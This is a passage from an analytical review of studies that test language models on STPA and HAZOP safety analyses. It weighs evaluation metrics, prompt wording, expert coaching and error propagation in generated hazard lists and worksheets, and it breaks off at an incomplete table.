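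For electricity demand management, the step-by-step scheme produced 12 items for one control action, a demand for excess capacity. Qi and colleagues judged that five of them broadly agreed with the expert analysis. This longer list shows the weakness of testing for a superset, which, like recall, does not penalize padding.

### What "outperform human experts" means

The 2023 version of the paper concludes that ChatGPT, used with extra care, can outperform human safety experts alone. Its evidence is that the expert-revised lists contain everything in the published lists and add to them. But the published list for braking is easy to improve on, because it has only four items, one of them without any context. It comes from a paper comparing HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and another method on the same braking system, so there is little reason to think the original experts tried to list every unsafe control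 action they could find.

The comparison is also between two groups of human experts, one that published its analysis and another that worked with ChatGPT. Perhaps ChatGPT made the difference, but the second group also had more rounds of revision and could see the finished list it was trying to beat. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to give similar experts the same hours and documents without ChatGPT.

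Qi and colleagues rate the expert-revised scheme highest of the three schemes for time, difficulty and required skill. Their result is reasonable evidence that experts can use ChatGPT's suggestions to extend a short analysis. It doesn't show that ChatGPT finds more than experts do, and in the braking case an expert had to supply the missing brake command.

### Complexity again, and the wording of the prompt

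Qi and colleagues also tested the effect of complexity and found none. They drew each of their two systems at three levels of detail, which gave 5 control actions at low complexity, 19 at medium and 30 at high. They asked ChatGPT about one control action at a time and recorded how many correct unsafe control actions it produced for each, and what share of its list was correct. Two independent teams of experts checked the results.

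Neither the number nor the share of correct items changed significantly between medium and high complexity. The number rose by 0.6 per command, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.1. The share fell by 2 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.

With only five low-complexity commands, Qi and colleagues could easily have missed a modest decline. But small groups can't fully explain why Diemert and Weber saw a decline and they didn't, because the intervals leave little room for a drop as large as the 19 points between Diemert and Weber's middle and most complex heaters. The two studies also used different units. Diemert and Weber counted words, so a muddled explanation lowered the score even when the conclusion was correct. Qi and colleagues counted whole unsafe control actions, and ChatGPT could write any number of them.

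The studies also set different tasks. To answer a question about a heater valve, the model has to follow the water through the tank. When asked to list what could go wrong with one command, it can choose the obvious cases, and the rest of the diagram may hardly matter. Qi and colleagues had also asked ChatGPT to generate the braking system's control diagrams at the three levels, so even a "high complexity" diagram was one the model could already describe. The versions of ChatGPT may have differed as well, and neither study's results separate that from the other explanations. Both systems are much smaller than a real plant or aircraft, so the effect of complexity at that scale is still unknown.

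The wording of the prompt had a clearer effect. For the electricity system, Qi and colleagues asked ChatGPT about each of 38 control actions using three different prompts, which gave 114 lists. One was the plain question. A generic prompt told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert, be specific and avoid redundant answers. An STPA-specific prompt named the controller, the command and the component that receives it, and asked for the type, context and hazard link of every unsafe control action.

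| Comparison | Correct items per command | Correct share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt against plain question | +1.3 (not significant) | +3 points (not significant) |
| STPA-specific prompt against plain question | −0.2 (not significant) | +9 points |
| STPA-specific prompt against generic prompt | −1.5 | +6 points |

The STPA-specific prompt made the lists cleaner but shorter. It produced 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than the generic prompt, or about 57 fewer over the 38 commands. Qi and colleagues had expected the specialised prompt to do better on both measures, and they suggest that its constraints made ChatGPT more conservative.

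The loss is barely significant, with an interval from −2.97 to −0.03. The test also treats the three sets of lists as if they came from unrelated commands, although every command appeared under all three prompts. A test on the differences within each command would have used the data better, and might have strengthened or weakened the result.

The shorter list is probably worse for a safety engineer, since missing rows do more harm than extra ones. That assumes the generic prompt's extra items were distinct. Qi and colleagues counted correct items without matching them to an expert list, so the 1.5 more per command could include two wordings of the same danger. Prompt wording also mattered elsewhere in their study, where rephrasing the opening question about braking hazards with the same keywords could change how many hazards ChatGPT listed.

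### GPT-4o and the *STPA Handbook*'s examples

Later models can read the control structure as a picture. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, gave GPT-4o the diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system from the *STPA Handbook*. In their method, engineers still do the first two steps of STPA, and the model then searches for unsafe control actions and causal scenarios.

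The prompt listed the losses and hazards, the four types, the five parts of a complete unsafe control action and some finished examples. It then asked for 50 unsafe control actions, and a similar prompt asked for 50 scenarios. Annotators who knew STPA labelled every item with nearly the same three categories that Diemert and Weber had used for words:

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
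|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 (78%) | 6 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
| 50 scenarios | 49 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

The researchers' success rate is the share in the first column, which measures precision as judged by expert review. They did not compare the 50 unsafe control actions with those in the Handbook, so recall is unknown. They also don't report whether the 50 covered every command in the diagram.

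Some of the difference between the 78% and the 36% of words that were correct and useful in January 2023 is surely progress. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also cite a 2024 test of GPT-4 by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas in which about half of the output was correct. But GPT-4o wrote one line per item, which leaves less room for error than a 120-word explanation. It could also choose which 50 dangers to write about, whereas the earlier ChatGPT had to answer for every guideword, including the awkward ones. Nobody ran GPT-4o on this system without the diagram, so we can only guess how much the diagram helped.

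The published examples vary in quality. "Autobrake Controller does not provide Brake command during emergency landing" includes a controller, a command and a context in which the omission is clearly dangerous. In a weaker example, the brake control unit fails to engage the autobrake "when required", which barely specifies a context. That example also links the failure to aircraft flying too close together, though wheel brakes have little to do with separation in flight.

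The scenarios' near-perfect score is more doubtful. The list of hazards in the prompt came from several of the Handbook's examples, so it included hazards of a satellite, a surveillance drone and a nuclear power plant as well as those of the aircraft. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 linked to these extra hazards, and the annotators accepted all 22, including a satellite communication error that prevents the collection of scientific data.

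Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the labels by saying that a scenario may link directly to a hazard without an unsafe control action in between. The Handbook allows that, but a satellite's radio is not part of an aircraft's brakes, and the researchers' own definition makes an item incorrect if it does not pertain to the system or its environment. Rejecting all 22 would leave 27 good scenarios out of 50, or 54%. That might be slightly harsh, because one of the extra hazards, coming too close to terrain or obstacles, could apply to an aircraft. But the remaining scenarios include a wing failure and an autopilot malfunction in mid-flight, which are also unrelated to the diagram.

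The unsafe control actions did not drift in this way. Each had to name a command, and all the commands were in the picture, so every item was about the wheel brakes and none mentioned the nuclear hazard. The scenario prompt, however, made the link to an unsafe control action optional, and GPT-4o seems to have worked down the list of hazards instead. The first five scenarios cover the first five hazards in order, and none mentions the wheel brakes. A stricter prompt might well have prevented this.

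Raeisdanaei and colleagues used five further examples from the Handbook to test whether GPT-4o could link hazards to losses. They asked it about 75 hazard-loss pairs and compared its answers with the Handbook's own links. Recall was 100% for all five systems, and F1 ranged from 67% for radiotherapy to 100% for the aircraft and car examples.

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. GPT-4o had an F1 of 95% in the military aviation example, but the reported figures imply that it linked all 21 pairs. The Handbook links 19 of them, so answering yes every time is enough to get that score. The radiotherapy example, which had the lowest score, is more informative. The model found all four of the Handbook's links, correctly rejected eight pairs and added four links that the Handbook lacks. At least one of the added links seems right, since a bystander's needless exposure to radiation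 could lead to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient".

All of these examples come from a free, widely read textbook, so GPT-4o may have seen the answers in training. The researchers acknowledge this, but they found that the model's items were largely different from the examples in the prompt. This rules out copying from the prompt, but GPT-4o may still have used material it partly memorized from elsewhere in the book or from the many papers that discuss it.

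### When nobody supplies the components

In most engineering projects, someone first has to draw the control structure from the design documents. Chen and Fleming (2026) tested part of that job in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen VL-Max to find control components, such as sensors and actuators, in 100 patents for technical systems, and compared the answers with a reference list for each patent. This comparison is larger than any of the earlier ones, but it scores components, not unsafe control actions.

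They put up to four differently worded prompts to each model and merged the answers. They then had the model check every candidate against the patent, again with up to four prompts, and kept those that won a majority. The averages over the four models were:

| Procedure | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Two prompts, merged | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Four prompts, merged | 0.92 | 0.17 |
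| Four prompts, merged, then four checks | 0.81 | 0.74 |

A single prompt missed about a third of the components. Asking again in different words recovered most of them, and Qi and colleagues could easily have tried this with their generic and STPA-specific prompts. However, it also produced a long list full of repeats. According to Chen and Fleming, the models rarely proposed anything plainly wrong, but "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" might be two names for one part, and each duplicate name lowers precision.

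Checking removed most of the repeats but also some real components, so recall fell from 92% to 81%. Chen and Fleming mention 92% recall and 73.8% precision together when discussing their method's limits, but no procedure achieved both.

They then had a program combine the components with the possible unsafe modes, which produced about 111 cases per patent, compared with about 4 when the models listed dangers freely. Chen and Fleming did not have experts judge how many of the 111 cases are dangerous, so the larger number measures how many combinations were covered, not how many hazards were found. Tetteh and colleagues also use a program to create a slot for every command and type of unsafe control action, which the model must fill or mark as not applicable.

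A program also can't enumerate combinations that include a part the model never found. Each of Chen and Fleming's combinations needs a sensor, a controller and an actuator. If a model finds each of these with a probability of 0.81, independently of the others, it finds all three for 0.81³, or about 53%, of the true combinations. Even with this respectable recall for components, nearly half of the combinations are missing before anyone asks which commands are unsafe.

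## What do models miss when they carry out STPA from the start?

In the first step of STPA, the analyst has to decide what the system is, whose losses count and which states of the system lead to them. No list of guidewords produces the answers. If a model leaves out a hazard at this stage, the gap is hard to see, because there is no table with a known number of cells to fill, as there is in the later search for unsafe control actions. Raeisdanaei and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the first two steps to engineers. In a well-documented attempt from 2024 to have a model do the first step, ChatGPT listed broken parts where STPA requires dangerous states of the whole system.

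The analyst has to start by drawing the system boundary. The *STPA Handbook* recommends drawing it around the parts that the designers have some control over. In the Handbook's example of a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material, a nearby city and the direction of the wind can together kill people. The designers can't control the wind, so the hazard is the release.

The choice is less obvious for the water heater. If the system is the tank and its controls, the hazard is water leaving the tank above 90 °C. If the designers also choose the plumbing, they can fit a valve that mixes in cold water before the tap. The system boundary then extends to the tap, so the hazard is scalding water at the tap, and water leaving the tank above 90 °C is only one of its causes.

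A hazard must also be something the designers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" can lead to a loss, but it is not a hazard, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to write each hazard in a fixed form (the system, the unsafe condition, and a link to the losses). They suggest combining some hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

Mistakes at this step carry over into later ones. Suppose an analyst studying a satellite lists "thermal control system malfunction" as a hazard but lists nothing about its orbit. Two steps later, the analyst asks whether firing the thrusters for too long could lead to a hazard. It doesn't lead to a thermal malfunction, so the analyst marks the cell as safe, even though it could leave the satellite in an orbit from which it cannot recover.

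### Twenty-two rounds for two hazards

*Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024) tested the newest ChatGPT at the time, because teams were reportedly already using it for STPA on safety-critical systems. Thomas, an MIT researcher who helped develop STPA, uploaded the STPA Handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT offered "Thermal Control System Malfunction" and many similar items. None met the Handbook's definition of a hazard or followed its format for stating one.

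Thomas then specified that the system was the satellite and asked ChatGPT to try again using the form for a system-level hazard. One new hazard was that the satellite's onboard processing unit fails to execute commands correctly. The sentence now began with the satellite but still described a component failure. ChatGPT nevertheless said that its hazards followed the STPA guideline.

Thomas compared the answers with results that human practitioners had produced for earlier satellites, mostly scientific ones:

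| Losses | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Death or injury on earth, in the air or in space | Satellite exposes people or sensitive equipment to radiated, toxic or energetic emissions |
| Loss of the scientific or telecommunications mission | Satellite enters an unstable or unrecoverable orbit or flight path |
| Financial loss of the satellite | Satellite is unable to collect or return mission data |
| Loss of other operations, such as other satellites | |

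(The rows don't pair up, since one hazard can lead to several losses.)

According to Thomas, ChatGPT never found some of these results and found others only after coaching. It ended with two hazards while the practitioners had three, so at least one of theirs had no separate match. The omissions are surprising because the Handbook's list of example hazards includes "Satellite is unable to collect scientific data", which ChatGPT could have adapted to a telecommunications satellite by changing only "scientific data".

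Coaching was slow because ChatGPT made the smallest change that would satisfy each request. It kept adjusting its original answer even when Thomas asked it to start over, and it fixed related mistakes only when Thomas pointed to each one. It dropped some of the Handbook's criteria from its answers, restored them when asked, and later dropped them again. Explaining the underlying idea, which usually works with students, had little effect. Dictating changes word for word worked well, but it also made it hard to say how much of the final pair of hazards was ChatGPT's own analysis.

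| | Person learning STPA (Thomas's estimates) | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of expert review | 1 to 3 | 22 |
| Time to learn the method | 20–30 minutes, once | – |
| Time to do this part of STPA | 10–20 minutes | About 120 minutes |
| Expert's time | 10–20 minutes | About 120 minutes |

Thomas concludes that ChatGPT took about ten times as long as a person, though the times in the table give a ratio of 6 to 12. For someone doing their first analysis, learning time should count too, which raises the person's total to 30–50 minutes and lowers the ratio to between 2.4 and 4.

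### How much weight the trial can bear

The trial was one session on one system with one version of ChatGPT. Thomas deliberately used plain prompts, as most proposals for using ChatGPT in STPA had suggested, and did not test prompts designed for the method. Such prompts can make a model's list cleaner, as Qi and colleagues' did. The model is also long out of date, so the trial is better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of how a current model would score.

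The human figures are estimates of what is typical, and nobody timed a group of learners on the same satellite. Thomas was both coach and judge, and a second judge might have accepted a hazard sooner, though probably not "thermal control system malfunction", which is the sort of entry the Handbook warns against.

The comparison also assumes a good human team. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, describe an audit of a government-funded project that had spent years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were experienced and highly educated, but they had no formal STPA training and no experienced facilitator. The auditors scored the project on 70 items from SAE J3307, an industry standard for STPA, using a scale from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed):

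| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The audited team used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required activities, much as ChatGPT did with the satellite. The audit covered one project that was already in trouble, so it does not represent ordinary projects. The standard also came out only in March 2025, so the engineers could hardly have followed it from the start. An untrained team may still be a more realistic alternative to ChatGPT than a student with an MIT facilitator, although ChatGPT also had a facilitator for two hours. Nobody has compared ChatGPT with an untrained team on the same system.

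### States of the whole system

The clearest omission in the satellite trial is whole-system states. Missing design information doesn't explain it, because the practitioners' three hazards apply to almost any satellite, and an analyst can write them without knowing the orbit, propellant or payload.

It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT lacked the rule. Chat programs often search a long upload and pass only some passages to the model, so ChatGPT may not have initially received the pages that define a hazard. But Thomas's second prompt asked for a system-level hazard and named the system. ChatGPT's answer was still about a processing unit, which looks more like faulty reasoning than missing input.

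Another approach besides coaching is to train a model on examples of good hazards. In *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, Martins, da Silva and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on concept-of-operations documents, which describe what a planned system is for and how people will use it. Each document was paired with a list of losses, hazards and constraints. On documents held back for testing, the model's lists had a BERTScore F1 of 0.80 against the reference lists. Experienced STPA analysts who read the output still occasionally found hazards that broke the Handbook's rules.

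The 0.80 measures how close the lists are in meaning, not what share of the hazards the model found. The reference analyses are also doubtful, because only 35 of the 134 documents in the collection were real and analysed by human experts. ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 99 documents and their analyses. If the fifth of the collection used for testing had the same mix, about 20 of its 27 reference analyses came from language models. A model could then score well by making the same mistakes as ChatGPT and Claude.

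Martins and colleagues also trained a program to check whether a sentence follows the Handbook's rules. They took most of its 1,084 example sentences from presentations at MIT's STPA workshops. Many of these broke the rules, so people make such mistakes too. The program was 96% accurate on constraints and 90% on losses, but only 79% on hazards.

Part of the reason may be that whether a sentence describes a hazard depends on the system boundary. "Battery overheats" is a component fault if the system is a satellite, but it can be a proper hazard if the system is the battery. The program was given each sentence without the system description, which a person would also need to tell the two cases apart.

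More elaborate prompting can at least produce output in the right form. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used GPT-4o to analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails. The prompts led it from the people affected to what those people value, then to losses, and finally to hazards. This produced 20 groups of people, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. GPT-4o then helped merge the hazards into 50, with people deciding how finely to divide them.

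Fifty is still at least five times as many as the Handbook recommends. Hong and colleagues deliberately made the list broad to include harms such as lost privacy and poor personalisation. They had no expert analysis to compare the list with, so its recall is unknown.

The published example hazards all start with "System", and some are real states of the whole app, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Others only name a missing feature. One hazard is that the system lacks a central dashboard or knowledge repository for monitoring its performance, and the proposed remedy was to build a dashboard.

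A dashboard that nobody looks at would remove this hazard as worded. When Hong and colleagues examined their new design, they found this problem: nothing ensured that an operator checked the dashboard regularly. "The app keeps giving wrong trail information and nobody notices" would have been a better hazard, because an unwatched dashboard does not prevent it. The app description contained enough information to write that sentence, so this too is a reasoning fault. The people supervising the merger also accepted the original wording.

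### Interactions between working parts

A list of component failures leaves out accidents in which every component works. One of the practitioners' satellite hazards is exposing people to radiated emissions, which a working transmitter can do if someone switches it on while technicians are beside the antenna. "Transmitter malfunction" would not cover this case, just as "thermometer failure" does not cover the water heater's badly placed thermometer.

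In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM, a method that examines how the functions of a system affect one another. Both models failed to use systems thinking when they worked alone, even though ChatGPT generally gave more comprehensive answers than Gemini and kept more closely to the requested format. Qi and colleagues had also concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention.

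These results are for models working alone. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, the safety researchers Sujan, Slater and Crumpton instead prompted ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) interactively on examples from healthcare and aviation. They were more hopeful about what the models could add to an analyst's work. Sujan took part in both studies, so a general hostility to the models is unlikely to explain the difference.

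A model can miss an interaction because it reasons poorly or because it lacks information about the system. General training text covers the fact that transmitters radiate, so failing to consider exposure at all is a reasoning fault. But the model can't determine whether this satellite has an interlock that blocks transmission on the ground unless someone supplies that fact.

### Links between the steps

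STPA links unsafe control actions to hazards, and hazards to losses. Reviewers need these links to check for gaps. For example, if no unsafe control action is linked to the hazard "satellite enters an unrecoverable orbit", the analyst has probably overlooked the thruster commands.

ChatGPT's second list of satellite hazards lacked explicit references to losses, although the form Thomas had asked for requires them. It described the hazards as "implicitly" linked to losses such as that of mission capability. Kaya and colleagues saw a broader version of this fault, in which ChatGPT and Gemini did not follow up on their own answers to earlier prompts.

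One such entry, from Hong and colleagues' examples for the trail app, is general enough to fit almost any software. According to the entry, delayed control actions can cause inefficiency, poor performance and user frustration. The action under analysis was data scientists changing the app's language model, but the entry doesn't identify the delayed change, the circumstances in which delay matters or any of the 50 hazards.

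These faults are unlikely to come from missing input. The model had produced the earlier steps itself, and Thomas's whole session, at only 6,400 words, was probably short enough for the model to take in.

Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas (2024) used GPT-4 to analyse ROLFER, a search-and-rescue drone system. They first discussed the system's purpose, components and operation with the model in detail, then led it through the steps of STPA and compared its results with those of a human safety team. According to Martins and colleagues' summary of the study, GPT-4 was useful for causal scenarios and safety specifications but weak at unsafe control actions and at verifying the human team's analysis.

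This pattern differs from that of the satellite trial and suggests that a good system description is not enough. To write an unsafe control action, the model must combine a command from the control structure with a dangerous context and a hazard from the first step. An acceptable causal scenario is easier to write, because almost any plausible story about a drone accident will sound relevant. Annotators can be generous in judging relevance, as they were when they accepted GPT-4o's satellite scenarios in an analysis of aircraft brakes.

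Charalampidou and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4 could greatly shorten a full STPA, whereas Thomas found that ChatGPT lengthened the part it attempted. These findings can both be right, because Charalampidou's team expected to save time on scenarios, specifications and the tedious search for duplicates. Thomas tested only losses and hazards, which require little writing, and most of the work there is deciding what to include.

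### Facts about the particular design

Thomas's satellite was generic, so the trial could not test whether ChatGPT would miss hazards specific to one design. Nobody specified the propellant, for example. Some satellites carry toxic fuel that can poison ground crews, and others use an inert gas. Without knowing the propellant, a model has to guess whether fuel poisoning is a hazard, so omitting it does not necessarily show bad reasoning.

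Supplying the documents solves only part of the problem. With a single prompt, Chen and Fleming's models missed many control components even though they had the patents. When a model's analysis misses a hazard, an engineer needs to check whether the relevant fact was in the prompt. If it wasn't, a better prompt may be enough. If it was, the model either overlooked the fact or failed to see why it mattered, and rerunning the analysis with that fact pointed out would help to tell which.

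A model can also write questions about missing information. GPT-4's questions about ROLFER helped the researchers understand the drone system better, which they counted among its main benefits. For the water heater, a question about where the thermometer sits in the tank might be the most useful thing a model could write before listing any causes.

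## Can models write a HAZOP worksheet from a plant drawing?

A chemical plant's piping and instrumentation diagram contains many of the facts that a model would otherwise need to be told. It shows the vessels, pumps, pipes, valves and instruments and how they connect. HAZOP teams work from this drawing, and many models now accept images, so a researcher can give a model the drawing and ask for a finished worksheet. Lee and colleagues tried this with four models in a study that appeared online in 2025. The worksheets read much like an expert's, but most of their scenarios were invalid.

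### How an error spreads through the worksheet

In a made-up example plant, a pump sends solvent from an open storage tank into a vessel pressurised to 4 bar. A check valve in the line lets liquid flow only towards the vessel. A level sensor on the vessel adjusts a control valve in the same line and sets off a high-level alarm. A relief valve on top of the vessel opens at 6 bar, and the pump can reach 9 bar.

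The model first has to read the symbols. If it mistakes the check valve for an ordinary hand valve, it will write under "reverse flow" that solvent can run back into the tank when the pump stops, and recommend fitting a check valve. An engineer with the drawing can correct that in a minute. It is worse if the plant has only a hand valve and the model takes it for a check valve, because the model will then list a safeguard that doesn't exist and recommend nothing. The pressure in the vessel could then push solvent back through the stopped pump until the tank overflows.

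The model next divides the drawing into nodes. Elhosary and Moselhi note in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in HAZOP Studies and Reports* that there is no single correct division, because participants may divide the plant by process flow or by main equipment. However it is divided, a deviation in one node can have consequences in another. If the pump and its line are one node and the storage tank is another, reverse flow in the first node causes a spill in the second. A model that considers only the first node will write "loss of flow to vessel" and miss the spill.

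Generating deviations is the easy part, but if a model misses one, the worksheet also lacks its causes and consequences. Some deviations matter mainly in a phase of operation that the drawing doesn't show. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) recounts how a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled during start-up in 2005, causing an explosion that killed 15 workers. A drawing shows the tower but not the order in which operators fill and heat it. Drawings also aren't to scale, as *Automation for HAZOP study* (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024) points out, so a model can't tell from one whether a leaking pump is next to a furnace.

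To trace a cause to its consequences, the model has to follow several connections in the right direction. Suppose the level sensor in the made-up plant reads low. The control valve opens wide, the vessel fills completely, and the pump raises the pressure past 6 bar. The relief valve then opens and discharges liquid solvent. To write that row, the model has to follow the sensor's signal to the control valve, the solvent from the pump to the vessel, and the relief line to wherever it ends. If it gets the control valve's action backwards, every later step will be wrong too.

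Crediting a safeguard takes more than finding it on the drawing. In this scenario, the high-level alarm won't sound because it depends on the same sensor that is reading low. If the cause were a control valve stuck open, the alarm would work and the worksheet could credit it. Engineers may have sized the relief valve to release gas, so determining whether it can pass enough liquid requires its data sheet and a calculation.

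These errors compound. If a row is valid only when the model gets all five steps right, and it gets each one right 80% of the time, then about 33% of rows (0.8⁵) will be valid, assuming the errors are independent. In practice the errors would cluster, because one misread valve introduces an error into every row that involves it. Some nodes might be sound and others worthless, so an engineer who spot-checked a few rows from a good node could easily and wrongly trust the whole worksheet.

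### Four models and one drawing

Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same drawing and the same standard prompt. The models had to carry out the whole HAZOP without human help, and they produced worksheets dozens of pages long. The researchers compared these with an expert's worksheet and also assessed the validity of the scenarios and the variety of the safeguards:

| Measure | Result |
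|---|---|
| Similarity to the expert's worksheet (F1) | Above 86% for all four models |
| Share of scenarios that were valid | 19% to 37% |
| Most scenarios per worksheet | 34.3 (Gemini) |
| Most safeguards per deviation | 1.79 (Gemini) |
| Lowest cost per worksheet | $0.011 (Llama) |

The first two rows look contradictory, but a pair of sentences about the made-up plant shows how both can be true:

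- The control valve in the feed line sticks open, so the level in the vessel rises and solvent escapes through the relief valve.
- The control valve in the feed line sticks shut, so the level in the vessel rises and solvent escapes through the relief valve.

The first scenario can happen, but the second can't, because a shut feed valve stops the flow into the vessel. The sentences share 22 of their 23 words, so an F1 that only counts shared words would be 22 ÷ 23, or 96%. A worksheet full of sentences like the second one could therefore score above 86%. HAZOP worksheets also repeat many stock phrases, such as "high pressure" and "valve fails closed", which makes any two of them look alike.

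The same thing happened when Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026), in *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*, tested how well several models could read a plant drawing by asking for the pressure at which a relief valve opens. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the correct answer, 6.0 bar, with a detailed explanation, and its response scored 0.58 for similarity to the short reference answer. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave the wrong pressure with a similarly detailed explanation and got a comparable score. In a HAZOP, such an error could lead a team to believe that the valve opens in time to protect a vessel when it doesn't.

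The share of valid scenarios is a much better guide than similarity, but it is a form of precision, so it covers only what the models wrote. Neither measures recall, so the results don't show how many of the expert's scenarios the models missed.

For the same reason, Gemini's lead in the number of scenarios isn't evidence of better coverage. If its share of valid scenarios was within the reported range, about 7 to 13 of its 34 scenarios were valid, and a reviewer would have to reject the other 21 to 27. At five minutes per scenario, checking all 34 would take nearly three hours. That review time matters far more than the price of generating the worksheet, which is about a cent for Llama.

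All these results come from a single drawing, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the percentages are not a reliable measure of what current models can do.

### Why the bias towards procedures matters

The safeguards in the models' worksheets were heavily biased towards procedural measures. In a HAZOP, these are typically operator training, regular inspections and written instructions, which all depend on someone acting correctly. A relief valve, which opens under pressure, and a trip, which shuts equipment down when an instrument reaches a set limit, both work without an operator noticing the problem and remembering what to do. *AI in HAZOP*, a guide by the consultancy Synergen OG, lists a mix of engineered, instrumented and administrative safeguards among the marks of a good HAZOP.

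Suppose, for example, that the vessel starts to overfill once a year, operators fail to respond in time in one case out of 10, and the relief valve fails in one case out of 100. The vessel would burst about once every 10 years with only the operators, every 100 years with only the relief valve, and every 1,000 years with both, if they fail independently.

A second procedure would probably help much less than the relief valve does. If the same operator must respond to the alarm and check the level every hour, an emergency elsewhere in the plant could make them miss both. The number of safeguards per deviation does not reflect this, because two instructions to one operator count as much as a relief valve and a trip.

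The bias is also odd for worksheets based on a drawing, because a piping and instrumentation diagram shows relief valves and trips but not whether anyone has trained the operators or inspects the pump. A model that lists training as an existing safeguard can't have got that from the drawing. It may be repeating what HAZOP worksheets usually contain, just as a model might add a thermal cut-out to the water heater. The team shouldn't credit such a safeguard unless someone confirms that the plant has it.

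The bias has a different effect in the recommendations column. The right remedy for the unreliable alarm in the made-up plant is a separate level switch that stops the pump. The recommendation "Remind operators to monitor the level" is cheaper and easier to accept, but it leaves operators relying on the same faulty reading.

A different prompt might reduce the bias, such as one that asks the model to list every relief valve, trip and alarm on the drawing, with its tag number, before considering any procedures. Lee and colleagues used one standard prompt, so we can't tell from their results whether the models have this bias in general or only with that wording.

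Even a complete list of engineered safeguards would need checking on site. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* points out that safeguards that look adequate on a worksheet may be bypassed or badly maintained. The drawing shows what the designers specified, so it would look the same even if maintenance staff had switched off a trip last month.

### Leading the model through the steps

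If a single prompt produces the whole worksheet, nobody can catch an error before it spreads. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) split the work for a portable water-production system into several prompts. They combined this with three other techniques: chain of thought, in which the model writes out its intermediate reasoning; atom of thought, which breaks a problem into small questions that the model can answer separately; and a few finished examples to imitate.

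Experts on the system then reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Coverage is the valuable addition because reviewers checking it can notice missing scenarios, which the share of valid scenarios doesn't measure. However, they can only notice that a scenario is missing if they think of it.

Fulford and colleagues see the model as an aid in early hazard identification, to be used with caution, and not as a replacement for the team. The *Digital Twins* review, which considered another version of their paper along with studies of other methods, similarly concluded that language models can support preliminary hazard identification but that experts have to check the results against the particular process. This conclusion is much weaker than a claim that a model can produce a finished HAZOP, and it doesn't show how many scenarios the prompting techniques add or correct.

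Liang and Sin's 2026 workflow, described in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, also uses several steps to generate deviations, causes, consequences, safeguards and recommendations. It produced about 200 worksheet rows for one process in 20 minutes. By comparison, Elhosary and Moselhi say a HAZOP of a typical chemical process takes one to eight weeks.

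Those figures measure different things, because much of a HAZOP team's time goes into deciding whether a cause is credible and whether the protection is enough. The team must still make those decisions when a model writes the draft. Even at three minutes per row, reviewing 200 rows would take ten hours. If only 37% of the rows were valid, the best rate in Lee and colleagues' study, the reviewers would also have to reject 126 of them. Liang and Sin's rows may be far better than that, but their study relied on qualitative expert assessment because few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison. Their result is good evidence of speed, but it doesn't establish recall or precision.

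Another way to avoid misread drawings is to have a person describe the plant in words. *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) examined 18 commercial tools and found only one that used a language model, HAZOP AI from the Scottish company Salus. Users typed a description of the process and equipment in each node, and the tool returned relevant past incidents, questions for the team and a partly filled HAZOP table.

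Typing in the descriptions was cumbersome, and users wanted the tool to take drawings instead. They also complained about hallucination and poor accuracy. The tool suited small studies better than large ones, and it became less accurate when a process differed from the examples it had been given. That drop in accuracy is a reason for caution about putting finished examples in prompts, since teams most need help with unusual plants. In The Chemical Engineer's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, the developers described plans to let users build process diagrams by drag and drop, which would give the tool the connections without making it interpret a picture.

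### Giving the model the connections as data

Lee and colleagues' results don't show whether the models misread the drawing or read it correctly and reasoned badly. Alimin and Schweidtmann ran an experiment in September 2025 that helps separate these explanations. They gave models the same drawing in different forms, including a high-resolution image and a graph. The graph is a text file that lists each piece of equipment with its properties and its links to other equipment, so the model doesn't have to recognise any symbols.

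They asked 19 questions, each twice. Eight were about single facts, such as a pump's design flow rate. Five required the model to trace a path, for example to find which valves would isolate a tank from everything upstream. Three asked for a prediction, such as what would happen if the heating fluid in a heat exchanger rose to 120 °C, which is close to what a HAZOP team asks under "more temperature". GPT-5-mini graded the answers against the researchers' own:

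| Task (number of questions) | GPT-5, image | GPT-5, graph | GPT-4o-mini, image | GPT-4o-mini, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
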